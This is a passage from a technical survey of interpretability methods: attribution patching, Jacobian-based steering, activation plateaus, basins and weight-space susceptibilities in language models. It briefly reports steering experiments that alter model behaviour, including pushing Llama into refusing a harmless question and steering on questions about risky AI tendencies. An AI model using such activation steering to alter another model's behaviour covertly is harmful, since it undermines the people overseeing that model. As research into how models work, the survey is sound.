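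The field language therefore doesn't change the prediction for a single push. It adds a way to describe how pushes propagate and combine, and a clear statement of the inverse problem. Users of the formula also need to know when it will fail, and work on attribution patching has gone further on that question.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, extend the formula by one order. For a push δ,

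δm ≈ a·δ + ½ δᵀKδ

where K is the matrix of second derivatives of m with respect to the activation. In the example with m = 2 and |a| = 0.5, suppose that the curvature along a is 0.1. After a push of length 4 along −a, the first term has lowered m by 2 but the second has raised it by 0.8, so m is still 0.8 and the decision stands. In this approximation it never flips, because m reaches a minimum of 0.75 at length 5 and then rises again.

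The reliability score is the size of the second term relative to the first. Here it is 0.4. At values near 1, the curvature may even change the sign of the effect. Computing the second term takes one extra backward pass and no patching, so a researcher can find the doubtful estimates before running any interventions. With the push divided into five steps, the correction reduced the error by up to 82 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights.

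They also found that most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network rather than the pushed component. In three families of models, the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature made them worse.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) traced 80 per cent of the total error in a GPT-2 illustration to four components. A component's error also tended to recur with the same sign from prompt to prompt, so they could measure the errors on a few prompts and correct the estimates for others of the same kind. On prompts that ask the model to complete a fact, this cut the error in the components' average effects by 75 to 79 per cent.

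Derivatives at the starting point don't reveal every case where the prediction fails. A transformer uses a softmax to set how much one position attends to another, and a softmax weight near 0 or 1 hardly changes when its score changes slightly. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight α becomes large only when the score has changed by about log(1/α), which is roughly 7 for α = 0.001. At the start, both the slope and the curvature are close to zero, so neither term of the expansion shows that a longer push would redirect the attention.

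Ordinary patching seems to depend little on such switches. In the same work, 90 per cent of the effect of swapping a whole activation vector remained when the attention weights were frozen. For a direction found by training, however, the part of the effect that bypassed the intended route ran largely through attention weights. A linear estimate that works for natural differences between prompts may therefore fail for pushes chosen by an optimiser.

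### Directions that the layers amplify

Attribution patching estimates which changes to activations would alter a given decision. We can also look for the pushes at one layer that most affect a later layer, whatever they do to the output. We find them using the Green function G between the two layers, which machine learning researchers call the layer-to-layer Jacobian. Its right singular vectors v₁, v₂, … are perpendicular vectors of length 1 at the earlier layer, and G stretches each vᵢ by a factor σᵢ, its singular value. The vector with the largest singular value, v₁, is the push of length 1 with the greatest linear effect on the later layer.

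Power iteration finds v₁ without computing all of G. It starts with a random vector w and computes Gw, the displacement that w would cause at the later layer. A backward pass then multiplies the result by the transpose of G, which brings it back to the earlier layer. *JIVE* (2026), which uses the technique to make the output of generative models more varied, gives the result as

GᵀGw = Σ σᵢ²(w·vᵢ)vᵢ

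Each round multiplies the component of w along vᵢ by σᵢ². If σ₁ = 2 and σ₂ = 1, the component along v₁ grows four times as much as the component along v₂ in every round, or about a thousand times as much over five rounds. After rescaling, w is then almost exactly v₁ or −v₁. To find several singular vectors, we start with several random vectors and keep them perpendicular to each other.

In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand steer a model, meaning they add a vector to its activations to change its behaviour. Their method, Power Steering, uses the leading singular vectors of the Jacobian between two layers, which it finds with about 15 forward passes. They compared it with two other methods on Qwen3-14B, using seven sets of questions about risky tendencies in AI systems. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) takes the average difference between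 activations on contrasting examples, and MELBO searches for an influential push by nonlinear optimisation.

Power Steering and MELBO both steered the model more strongly than CAA, and their vectors transferred better from one set of questions to another. The two performed about equally on the logit difference at the first token. MELBO did modestly better on generated text but required much more compute. Their similar performance suggests that derivatives at the starting point contain much of the information needed for steering, even though the pushes are large enough to change behaviour.

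Ayyub and Strand found effective vectors most easily at prompts with a decision fork, where the model could decide either way. This may be because m is close to zero at a fork, so that even an ordinary change in m flips the decision, or because the network amplifies pushes more strongly there. To distinguish the two explanations, one would have to compare the change in m per unit of push at forks and at other prompts.

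To see what a push along vᵢ does to a decision, let b be the sensitivity of m at the later layer, and let uᵢ be the direction in which the push arrives there. The chain rule gives

δm ≈ ε σᵢ (b·uᵢ)

If uᵢ is perpendicular to b, the push leaves m unchanged to first order, however large σᵢ is.

### Strong responses and fragile decisions

Measuring the response at the output avoids this problem but creates another. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, measure how far a push moves the model's whole prediction for the next token. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a small push δ it is approximately

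½ δᵀFδ, with F = GᵀCG

where G now runs from the pushed layer to the last one. C is the covariance of the vectors that the model uses to score the tokens, with each token weighted by its current probability. F is the Fisher information of the output, expressed in terms of the activation. As in the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, a covariance in the undisturbed system determines the response to a push. The fluctuations in this case are those of a token drawn at temperature 1.

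The size of the response depends heavily on the direction of the push. In GPT-2 small, the eigenvalues of the response matrix F fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. Wang and colleagues used F to design pushes that raise the probability of a grammatical form, such as "runs" in place of "run", while disturbing the other predictions as little as possible. Without F, the same procedure caused a median of 1.3 times as much disturbance in GPT-2 small, and 1.8 and 2.5 times as much in the early and middle layers of two larger models. In this case, F correctly predicted which pushes would have fewer side effects.

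F is less suited to predicting flips. When there are only two possible outputs, its only non-zero eigenvalue is p(1 − p)|a|², with an eigenvector parallel to a. This eigenvalue depends on how close p is to 0.5 as well as on how strongly m responds. If m = 1 and |a| = 0.5, the eigenvalue is 0.049 and the predicted distance to a flip is 2. If m = 8 and |a| = 8, the eigenvalue is 0.021 and the distance is 1. The second decision is closer to flipping, but it seems more stable because the first small step hardly changes the probabilities.

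Datta, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *A Geometrical Approach to Finding Difficult Examples in Language*, tested the largest eigenvalue on networks that classify texts. They pushed the embeddings of 500 Yelp reviews along the leading eigenvector and searched for the shortest push that changed each review's classification. Reviews with larger eigenvalues needed shorter pushes, but the correlations for three types of network were only −0.36 to −0.41. On two collections of news articles they were weaker, between −0.19 and −0.31. A linear relationship therefore accounts for at most 17 per cent of the variation in push length. The eigenvalue was more useful for finding extreme cases. Random word substitutions changed the classification about 85 per cent of the time for the Yelp reviews with the highest eigenvalues, but about 10 per cent of the time for those with the lowest.

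Testing a network with random noise can also make it seem more stable than it is, for the same reason that the random push in the earlier example needed a length of 111. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, trained networks to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, such as aeroplanes and cats. They used the gradient to find a small change that altered the answer for about 90 per cent of the test images, then tried 2,000 random changes on each of those images. When the random changes were up to twice as long as the gradient-based change, at least one altered the answer for only 0.17 per cent of the images. The share rose to 2.6 per cent at up to five times the length and 41 per cent at up to ten times.

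Sutton and colleagues prove that near a flat decision boundary, the chance that random noise crosses it falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. This explains why noise is so ineffective, but a flat boundary would make it even less effective than it was. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so if the boundary were flat, a random change ten times as long as the shortest successful one would typically cover only 18 per cent of the distance to it. In 2,000 attempts, such changes should succeed for about three images in 100,000, not 41 per cent of them. Either the boundary curves towards the images in other directions, or the gradient search did not find the nearest crossing. If the crossings it found were 1.6 times as far away as the nearest ones on every image, that alone would explain the difference.

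A strong response can also be unreliable from one input to the next. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied the curvature of the prompt-averaged loss with respect to a steering vector, in three models with seven or eight billion weights. The main part of this curvature has the same form as F. They isolated the part of a CAA vector along the 15 most sharply curved directions, which made up only 1 to 5 per cent of the vector's squared length. Steering with this part alone moved behaviour the wrong way on 53 to 100 per cent of inputs, depending on the model, layer and task.

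Azizi and colleagues explain that the later layers amplify such pushes strongly, but differently for each input. This is compatible with F, which contains products of gradients that stay the same if a is replaced by −a. Averaging F over many inputs therefore shows where the response is strong, but not its sign, which determines the direction each decision moves.

*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) interprets a response by comparing it with the final outcome. The method starts from an uninformative image and gradually reveals two versions of an image that differ in one respect, such as the background. At each stage, it records the difference between the network's scores for the two versions. If the complete images get clearly different scores, differences with the same sign as the final one count as evidence, and those with the opposite sign count as contradiction. If the complete images get nearly the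 same score, any difference along the way counts as fragility. The three parts add up to the total size of the response.

In an audit of 72 image classifiers, the largest part of the response matched a separately measured behaviour in 96.4 per cent of cases, compared with 35.0 per cent for the total response alone. But the cases had been matched to have almost the same total, so the total could hardly do better than guessing among three options. A more informative result is that revealing the images region by region, instead of sharpening them all at once, raised the total response by nearly 80 per cent. Evidence barely changed, but fragility more than quadrupled. The size of a response can therefore depend heavily on how the experimenter applies the change, even when the endpoints stay the same. Fragility here does not measure how far a decision is from flipping. Lei You notes that it can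 come from an uncertain decision boundary or merely from the unnatural appearance of half-revealed images.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *SPARK* that their susceptibility measures the intensity of a response and does not directly predict whether the answer will be correct. They add a little random noise to a prompt's embeddings and define susceptibility as the average squared relative change in the activations at a later layer. To first order, this is the sum of the squared singular values of the Jacobian from the input to that layer, divided by the squared length of the activation. This measure does not involve the logit difference, and it is unrelated to susceptibilities under a posterior, which describe variation in the weights.

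Their susceptibility also depends strongly on prompt length. In their algorithmic problems, harder questions had longer prompts and produced weaker responses, and one could mistake those weaker responses for a failure to reason. They therefore fitted the trend of susceptibility with length and used each prompt's deviation from it to choose examples for building a steering vector. Qwen3-8B solved 82.4 per cent of 500 mathematics problems without steering and 83.8 per cent with examples chosen by raw susceptibility. Correcting for length raised this to 84.8 per cent, a gain of five problems.

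## Larger pushes: plateaus, thresholds and basins in activation space

A first-order estimate assumes that a network responds to a large push in the same proportion as to a small one. In the early layers of a trained language model, this assumption often fails because the output hardly changes at first as the push grows, then changes sharply within a narrow range of push sizes. Researchers call the flat stretch an activation plateau. A decision can therefore look stable under every small push and still lie close to a boundary.

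### Rotating an activation until the output changes

The usual experiment turns the activation instead of adding a vector to it. Let a be the activation at the last token and d the direction to test. Remove the part of d that is parallel to a, scale the rest to length 1 and call it u. The rotated activation

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) |a| u

has the same length as a and makes an angle α with it. A rotation by α moves the activation a distance of 2|a| sin(α/2), which is 17 per cent of its length at 10° and 68 per cent at 40°.

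Keeping an activation's length fixed separates the effect of changing its direction from the effect of changing its length, and the two can differ greatly in size. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) found that in Pythia, a family of small language models, changing the direction raised the loss up to 42.9 times as much as changing the length. Other architectures behaved differently.

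In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) insert a(α) at layer 2 and run the remaining layers. They then measure how far the residual stream at the second-to-last layer is from its value in the undisturbed run. They repeat this for 30 short prompts over a range of angles and take the median distance at each angle. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which the median distance exceeds a threshold. To compare two directions, they set the threshold at half the maximum median distance for the less responsive direction, so that both directions exceed it.

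Crossing this threshold means that later activations have changed, but the model's decision may not have. In its discussion, *Finding features in Transformers* (2026) reports a test on Qwen3 in which activations from English prompts were rotated towards Mandarin. The generated text began to change at about the same angle as the internal response. The share of Mandarin tokens peaked at about 80 per cent near 20°, close to the peak of the internal response.

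### Plateaus in GPT-2 and stable regions in OLMo

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated early activations of GPT-2 small in random directions. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started from an artificial vector with the statistics of real activations, the probabilities began to change immediately.

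Some of the flatness came from measuring the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows with the square of a small push, so its curve always starts flat. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, obtained a step-shaped curve even for pushes just before the final readout, where no layers remain to create a plateau. When they measured the distance between final-layer activations instead, the plateau became a gentle, nearly straight slope. For pushes towards another real activation, this slope had changed by more than 10 per cent at an average push length of about 12, and the curve was steepest at about 21. A typical activation at that layer has a length of 56, so the linear range was roughly a fifth of that.

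Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that pushes towards another real activation left the plateau earlier than pushes in random directions. Heimersheim became less confident in this result after *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) showed how much it depends on the choice of random directions. For example, directions that subtract the original activation change the output more than those that do not.

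Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with points on a straight line between the activations from two real prompts. They used OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. When the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very", the output stayed almost constant along the line, jumped, and then stayed almost constant again. The logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve, so the model's decision also changed at the jump. When the prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues concluded that activation space contains stable regions with sharp boundaries.

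They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. In randomly initialised models the curves were close to straight, and they became steeper with training and with model size. An untrained transformer already contains normalisation layers and attention, so the architecture alone does not produce plateaus. To also rule out the size of the weights as the cause, the random network would need the same weight variances as the trained one.

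Stable regions are much larger than the cells of a piecewise-linear network. Each neuron in such a network switches at a threshold, and these thresholds divide the input space into cells where the network is exactly linear. Qwen2 has smoother neurons, so Janiak and colleagues counted the gates that changed sign between two prompts. Gates are the units that control the flow through a feed-forward layer. Hundreds or thousands of them changed sign in the last layer alone, while the output typically crossed one boundary between stable regions. Most of these switches therefore have little effect on the output by themselves.

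The boundaries may follow differences in meaning, as Janiak and colleagues suggest, but the identity of the last token also matters. The random pairs with the smoothest curves shared their last token, while those with the steepest did not. After a single layer, the activation may still mostly represent that token. Janiak and colleagues found similar curves in several other model families, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception may depend on the version of Gemma or the method.

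### Which parts of the network make a plateau

A plateau could come from ordinary components such as normalisation layers, which rescale the activation, or attention, whose weights saturate near 0 and 1. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, tested both explanations in GPT-2 Large. Their curves looked almost the same in a version of the model without normalisation layers. That version began as an ordinary GPT-2, so a model trained without normalisation from the start might behave differently.

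Fixing the output of every attention block at its average over the whole path between two prompts left the plateaus in place, but doing the same to the feed-forward blocks removed them. The plateaus therefore don't require attention to saturate. They could still come from saturation inside the feed-forward blocks, which is the most likely mechanism. The final readout is also an unlikely cause, because the difference between real and random vectors vanished when Heimersheim and Mendel pushed at the last layer of GPT-2 small instead of an early one.

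Each additional layer between the push and the measurement flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary. A mild effect repeated at every layer is enough to explain this. Let x be the position on the line between two activations, from 0 to 1, and suppose that every layer changes x to 3x² − 2x³. This S-shaped function leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and has a slope of only 1.5 at 0.5. After five layers, 0.4 becomes 0.03 and 0.6 becomes 0.97. After ten, the slope of the combined function at 0.5 is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

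Shinkle and Heimersheim also computed the gradients of the feed-forward blocks along the path. The gradients were small on the plateaus and peaked at the boundary.

### Slope and distance to the boundary

A gradient measured on a plateau is therefore a poor guide to the distance to a flip. Suppose that m = 4 and that we can push in two directions. In the first, m follows a sigmoid from 4 down to −4:

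m(t) = 4 − 8/(1 + exp(−(t − 3)/0.3))

where t is the length of the push. In the second, the activation starts at the steepest point of a different sigmoid, which levels off at m = 1:

m(t) = 7 − 6/(1 + exp(−2t))

The linear predictions in the table use the slopes at t = 0, which are −0.0012 in the first direction and −3 in the second.

| Push length | First direction: m | Linear prediction | Second direction: m | Linear prediction |
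|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 3.99 | 4.00 | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.72 | 4.00 | 1.11 | −2.00 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 1.01 | −5.00 |
| 4 | −3.72 | 4.00 | 1.00 | −8.00 |

Extrapolating from the gradient gives a distance of about 3,300 to the decision boundary along the first direction, but the actual distance is 3. Along the second direction, it gives a distance of 1.33, but the decision never flips. Ranking the directions by slope would therefore wrongly identify the second as the more fragile.

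The second-order correction from Zhang and Wang does not solve the problem, because the curvature on the plateau is tiny too. For a push of length 3 in the first direction, their reliability score of 5 is a clear warning, but the corrected estimate is still a fall of only 0.02.

Slope and distance therefore need separate measurements. Finding the distance requires increasing the push in steps until m changes sign, which takes several forward runs per direction. Derivatives at the starting point may still help choose which directions to try, as they did in Ayyub and Strand's Power Steering.

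### Do features have their own thresholds?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used the plateau-breaking angle to test the error-correction theory of why plateaus exist. The theory builds on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a language model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so every active feature leaves small traces along many others. According to the theory, the layers must suppress these traces while letting real features through in order to compute reliably. The theory predicts that the model responds more readily to a push along one feature than to a push of the same size spread over several.

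The test compares two directions with their mixtures. Suppose that a push towards "wealth" and a push towards "gender" each break the plateau at the angle α₁. In an equal mixture, the component along each direction is only 71 per cent of the total. If the model responds to the total size of the push, the mixture also breaks the plateau at α₁. If each direction has a completely independent threshold, the mixture must go further, until sin α is 1.41 times sin α₁. An exponent p describes the cases in between:

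xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

Here x and y are the push's components along the two directions when the plateau breaks, each divided by the value at which a push along that direction alone would break it. The exponent p is 2 if the break depends on the push's total size, and infinite if the two directions have independent thresholds.

In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for 318 pairs of contrastive directions. Each contrastive direction is an average activation difference, like a CAA vector, for one concept such as tense or language. The median was 2.19 for directions from a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into candidate features, and 2.16 for directions from MELBO, which searches for influential pushes. It was 2.02 for random directions and 1.97 for principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. The strictest control used average differences between randomly paired prompts,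 which have the statistics of contrastive directions but no shared concept, and its median was also 2.02.

The result for contrastive directions also held in five other models, at other layers, and with other measures of response. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned these directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

The effect is consistent but small. With p = 2.3, the formula gives a threshold for an equal mixture that is less than 5 per cent above that of a single direction, compared with 41 per cent for independent thresholds. The true effect may be larger, because the directions are estimates of the model's features. In an artificial network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 when measured along the exact directions and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

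An exponent above 2 for one pair could also come from a linear response. If the effects of two pushes partly cancel at the later layer, their mixture needs a larger angle, and the boundary can look like one with p = 2.4. Reversing one direction would test this. If the response is linear, the effects would then reinforce each other and p would drop below 2, but with separate thresholds it would stay above 2. Cancellation and reinforcement should be about equally common over many pairs, so the median of 2.30 is better evidence for separate thresholds than any single pair.

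The pattern could also have a cause other than error correction. In a comment on the 2024 work, Lawrence Chan argued that any model with reliable behaviour must tolerate small variations in its input, and that if it also reads information along particular directions, it will respond more strongly to pushes along those directions, with or without superposition. Such an explanation would also have to account for the exponent, which is a more specific finding, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus may reflect learned robustness. In preliminary experiments, they searched for directions with the highest p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

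### Basins and steering between them

A plateau shows that a push had little effect on a later layer. An attracting basin is a region into which the layers pull displaced activations. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (October 2026), Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues reported evidence of such basins in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with seven or eight billion weights. They drew a circle through an activation, centred on the origin, and passed every point on it through several layers. At each angle they measured the speed, which is how far the output moves per unit of rotation. Where the speed is low, the layers draw neighbouring points together relative to the rest of the circle.

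Real activations lay in regions of low speed. A band of high speed usually separated two real activations on a circle through both, while pairs of artificial activations tended to share one region. The artificial activations were either drawn from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real ones or made by shuffling each coordinate among real activations. The height of the band distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model and the type of artificial activation. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real pair has a higher band than a randomly chosen artificial pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

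Low speed does not prove that activations return after a push. Finlayson and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by inserting artificial activations at different layers. Real activations usually grow in length from layer to layer, but many of the artificial ones shrank at first. Over the following layers, their growth approached the normal rate, as if they had moved into a region of natural activations. This suggests that activations return to the region as a whole. Showing that a pushed activation returns towards its own starting point would require tracking its distance from the undisturbed run through the layers.

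The boundaries between basins also matched changes in behaviour. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from helpful answers lay in different basins along a refusal direction. Finlayson and colleagues asked the model why the sky is blue and moved only the activation of the first response token into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations of later tokens fell into the refusal basin without further pushes.

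In a larger test, Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. They adjusted the strength of the added vector for each token so that the activation landed at the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin. On 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia, this left 10.6 per cent of the predicted tokens in a non-Chinese script, compared with 11.2 per cent for a fixed strength tuned on other Wikipedia text. On other web text, it left 6.6 per cent, compared with 8.2 per cent for the fixed strength. The best possible strength for each token would have left 4.4 per cent on Wikipedia and 3.9 per cent on the other text, so the basin rule closed 9 per cent of the gap between the fixed and best strengths on Wikipedia and 37 per cent on the other text.

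Adjusting the strength would also help in a model without basins. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a network made of a linear readout and a softmax. In this network, the total probability of the target concept still rises along an S-shaped curve as the push grows, and the strength at which a given token becomes most likely depends on the context. Thresholds in the output probabilities and gains from adjusting the strength can therefore both occur without basins. Comparing the point of lowest speed with another rule that adapts to each token, such as rotating every activation by the same angle, would show whether it is a particularly good target.

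### Basins without a known energy function

In a network, "basin" can be given a measurable definition as a region of activation space where later layers reduce the displacement caused by a push. "Metastable state" can be used the same way, although a fixed network has no noise that could eventually carry an activation over a barrier. In physics, both terms usually refer to an energy function whose minima are the stable states and whose barriers determine how much energy it takes to leave them. Nobody has shown that such a function governs the forward pass of a trained transformer.

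Simplified models of attention do have energy functions. In *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025), tokens gather in clusters that last for an exponentially long time. The energy stays constant while the clusters persist and rises sharply each time clusters merge. These dynamics follow an energy function only when the weights meet special conditions. *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime* (2026) treats one such case, in which the matrix that compares tokens equals plus or minus the matrix that determines what they pass on.

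Bethencourt de León and Holm (2026), in *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics*, avoid such conditions by holding the tokens fixed. If a token gives other tokens the attention weights Aⱼ on the basis of scores sⱼ, the free energy is

F = −Σ Aⱼsⱼ + τ Σ Aⱼ log Aⱼ

where τ is a temperature. They prove that the usual softmax weights are its only minimum. This describes how one attention head distributes its weights, not how activations move through the layers. To describe moving tokens, they add momenta and new equations of motion, which ordinary transformers do not have.

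All three theories concern attention, whereas Shinkle and Heimersheim traced plateaus to the feed-forward blocks. If a feed-forward block moved activations straight downhill on an energy landscape, with distance measured in the ordinary way, its response matrix would be symmetric, which researchers could test. A small push along direction A would change the output along direction B by as much as an equal push along B would change it along A. A simple feed-forward block multiplies the activation by a matrix W₁, applies an activation function to each neuron and multiplies the result by a matrix W₂. Its response matrix is symmetric if W₂ is the transpose of W₁. The artificial network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim has this form, but ordinary training does not enforce it.

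## Susceptibilities measured by sampling nearby weights

Pushing on an activation tests one network, with fixed weights, on one input. The research group Timaeus instead lets the weights vary and considers small changes to the training data. If legal text made up slightly more of a language model's training data, the networks that fit the data well would be slightly different, in some parts more than others. To estimate these differences without retraining, Timaeus lets the weights of one trained network fluctuate around their trained values and measures covariances, just as a physicist can find a magnet's susceptibility with the field switched off.

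### From a change in the data to a covariance

*Structural Inference* starts from L(w), the average loss of a network with weights w over the data distribution q. The posterior assigns to each w the probability density

p(w) = exp(−nβL(w)) π(w)/Z

where n is the number of data points, β is a chosen constant and π is the prior, a distribution over weights chosen in advance. Z makes the total probability equal to 1. This is a Boltzmann distribution with L as the energy and 1/(nβ) as the temperature, weighted by the prior.

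The push replaces a small share h of the data with data from another distribution q′, such as legal text. Because the loss is an average over the data, it becomes L + hΔL, where ΔL(w) is the loss on q′ minus the loss on q. The posterior average of an observable φ(w) is then N/Z, with

N = ∫ φ exp(−nβ(L + hΔL)) π dw

and Z the same integral without φ. Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of −nβΔL, so at h = 0

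dN/dh = −nβ Z⟨φΔL⟩

dZ/dh = −nβ Z⟨ΔL⟩

The quotient rule combines the two:

d⟨φ⟩/dh = (dN/dh)/Z − (N/Z)(dZ/dh)/Z = −nβ(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩)

The last bracket is the covariance of φ and ΔL. *Structural Inference* defines the susceptibility as the response divided by nβ:

χ = (1/(nβ)) d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

The formula for the magnet lacks the minus sign because the field lowers the energy of aligned spins, while this push raises the loss wherever ΔL is positive.

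The derivation assumes nothing about the shape of the loss, and the averages on the right require only the original data mix. The size of χ depends on how different q′ is from q, so *Structural Inference* warns against comparing magnitudes between datasets. Comparing two components' responses to the same dataset is safer, although their overall scales can also differ.

### One component and one token

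To study a single component C, such as an attention head, *Structural Inference* fixes all the other weights at their trained values. The observable φ_C is the rise in the overall loss when only the weights of C vary:

φ_C(w) = L(w) − L(w*)

where w* stands for the trained weights. The data push can be just as specific. Giving slightly more weight to a single token y after a context x produces the per-token susceptibility

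χ_xy = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

where ℓ_xy = −log p(y|x, w) is the loss on that token. The susceptibility to a whole dataset is the average of χ_xy over its tokens.

Suppose that three sampled settings of a head's weights raise the overall loss by 0, 0.02 and 0.04. If the loss on token A is 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 at these settings, damage to the head also worsens the prediction of A, and χ is −0.0037. *Structural Inference* describes this as the head expressing A. If the loss on token B is 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, the same damage makes B more likely, χ is +0.0016, and the head suppresses B.

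A dataset can have a susceptibility near zero even when its individual tokens do not, because positive and negative per-token values can cancel. For one head and a sample of ordinary web text, the positive values summed to about 128,000 and the negative ones to about −130,000. Web text already makes up much of the training data, so adding more of it hardly changes the mix.

This susceptibility also differs from the gradient-based sensitivity used for activations. Near a minimum of the loss, φ_C is roughly bowl-shaped. If the bowl is symmetrical and a token's loss slopes steadily across it, the rise on one side cancels the fall on the other, and the loss has zero covariance with φ_C. The expansions in Elliott and Murfet show that the leading contributions come from the curvature of the token's loss and any asymmetry of the bowl. A head can therefore have a large gradient on a token but a small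 susceptibility to it.

### Sampling near a trained checkpoint

Nobody can compute these averages exactly for a network with millions of weights, and even sampling from the full posterior is infeasible. *Structural Inference* therefore uses a prior that keeps the samples close to the trained weights:

π(w) ∝ exp(−γ|w − w*|²/2)

The samples come from SGLD, which adds noise to gradient descent. Each step changes the weights by

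−(ε/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise

where ε is the step size and the noise has variance ε in every weight. The first term moves the weights towards lower loss and the second pulls them back towards the checkpoint. Each gradient comes from a small batch of data.

The constants β and γ determine which fluctuations the sampler can see. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature a, an exact sampler would produce a variance of

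1/(nβa + γ)

*Structural Inference* uses nβ = 30 and γ = 300. In a direction with curvature a = 1, γ reduces the variance from 0.033 to 0.0030, but for a = 100 the reduction is only from 0.00033 to 0.00030. The prior affects the spread more than the loss does in directions with curvature below γ/(nβ) = 10. The ordinary Bayesian posterior has β = 1, so its nβ is the number of training examples. The sampled distribution is therefore much hotter than that posterior.

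Each component needs its own chain of samples, in which only its weights vary. A further chain varies all the weights, because a change in the data shifts the whole posterior. After rearrangement, the estimate for one token is

−Cov_C(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L) + ⟨φ_C⟩_C (⟨ℓ_xy − L⟩_all − ⟨ℓ_xy − L⟩_C)

where C marks averages over the component's chain and "all" marks the average over the other one. The estimate omits a constant factor for each component, which disappears when the results for every component are rescaled to the same spread. The interpretation as expression or suppression rests on the covariance in the first term. The second term includes the average over the chain in which everything varies, and this average is the same for every component.

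*Structural Inference* compared the susceptibility to each dataset with the average of its per-token values. Each dataset made up 10 per cent of the altered mix, so the per-token averages should have been ten times as large. The fitted factor was 9.79, with a correlation of 0.958. This is a useful check on the sampling noise and the code, but both quantities are covariances measured on the original mix. Testing the predicted response itself would require running the sampler on the altered mix and comparing the averages of φ_C with those from the original.

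Even a perfect sampler would describe a distribution over weights, whereas gradient descent produces one set of weights. Elliott and Murfet acknowledge that these weights are only approximately at a minimum of the loss, although the theory connecting susceptibilities to the shape of the loss assumes that they are at one. They also cite a proof that the estimates converge to the true susceptibilities as nβ goes to infinity and β goes to zero, but this does not establish how accurate the estimates are at nβ = 30. According to *Structural Inference*, the effect of the sampler's settings on the estimates is still poorly understood.

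### Attention heads in a small transformer

*Structural Inference* applied the method to a language model with 3 million weights and two layers. Each layer has eight attention heads, which move information between token positions, and no feed-forward block. The researchers drew 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen datasets, including legal opinions, computer code, patents and emails. For each layer, they arranged the per-token susceptibilities in a response matrix with one row per token and one column per head, and standardised the columns.

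They then used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns across the heads that account for most of the variation between tokens. In both layers, one pattern accounted for nearly all of this variation.

| Component | Share of variance, layer 0 | Share of variance, layer 1 | Interpretation in *Structural Inference* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word boundaries; all heads respond alike |
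| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction circuit against the other heads |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Bracket matching, less clearly |

With eight standardised columns, these first shares imply that the average correlation between heads is about 0.95 in layer 0 and 0.99 in layer 1. Word endings, closing brackets and repeated sequences had positive susceptibilities for nearly all heads, while word beginnings and spaces had negative ones. *Structural Inference* interprets this pattern as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words.

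The shared term in the estimator is another possible cause. It is positive for any token whose loss rises unusually fast when all the weights fluctuate together, and it shifts the values for all heads in the same direction. It also complicates the usual reading of the sign, which would imply that every head suppresses word endings. Repeating the analysis with the covariance term alone would show how much of the first component comes from the shared term.

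The second component is small but much more informative about the network. An induction circuit continues sequences that have appeared before. For example, if "Harry Potter" appeared earlier, the circuit makes "Potter" more likely after "Harry". Earlier work by the same group found that this model's circuit consists of two induction heads in layer 1 and three heads in layer 0 that supply them with information. The second component separated exactly these five heads from the other eleven. The circuit tended to express repeated sequences and the other heads to suppress them, while the roles were reversed for word endings.

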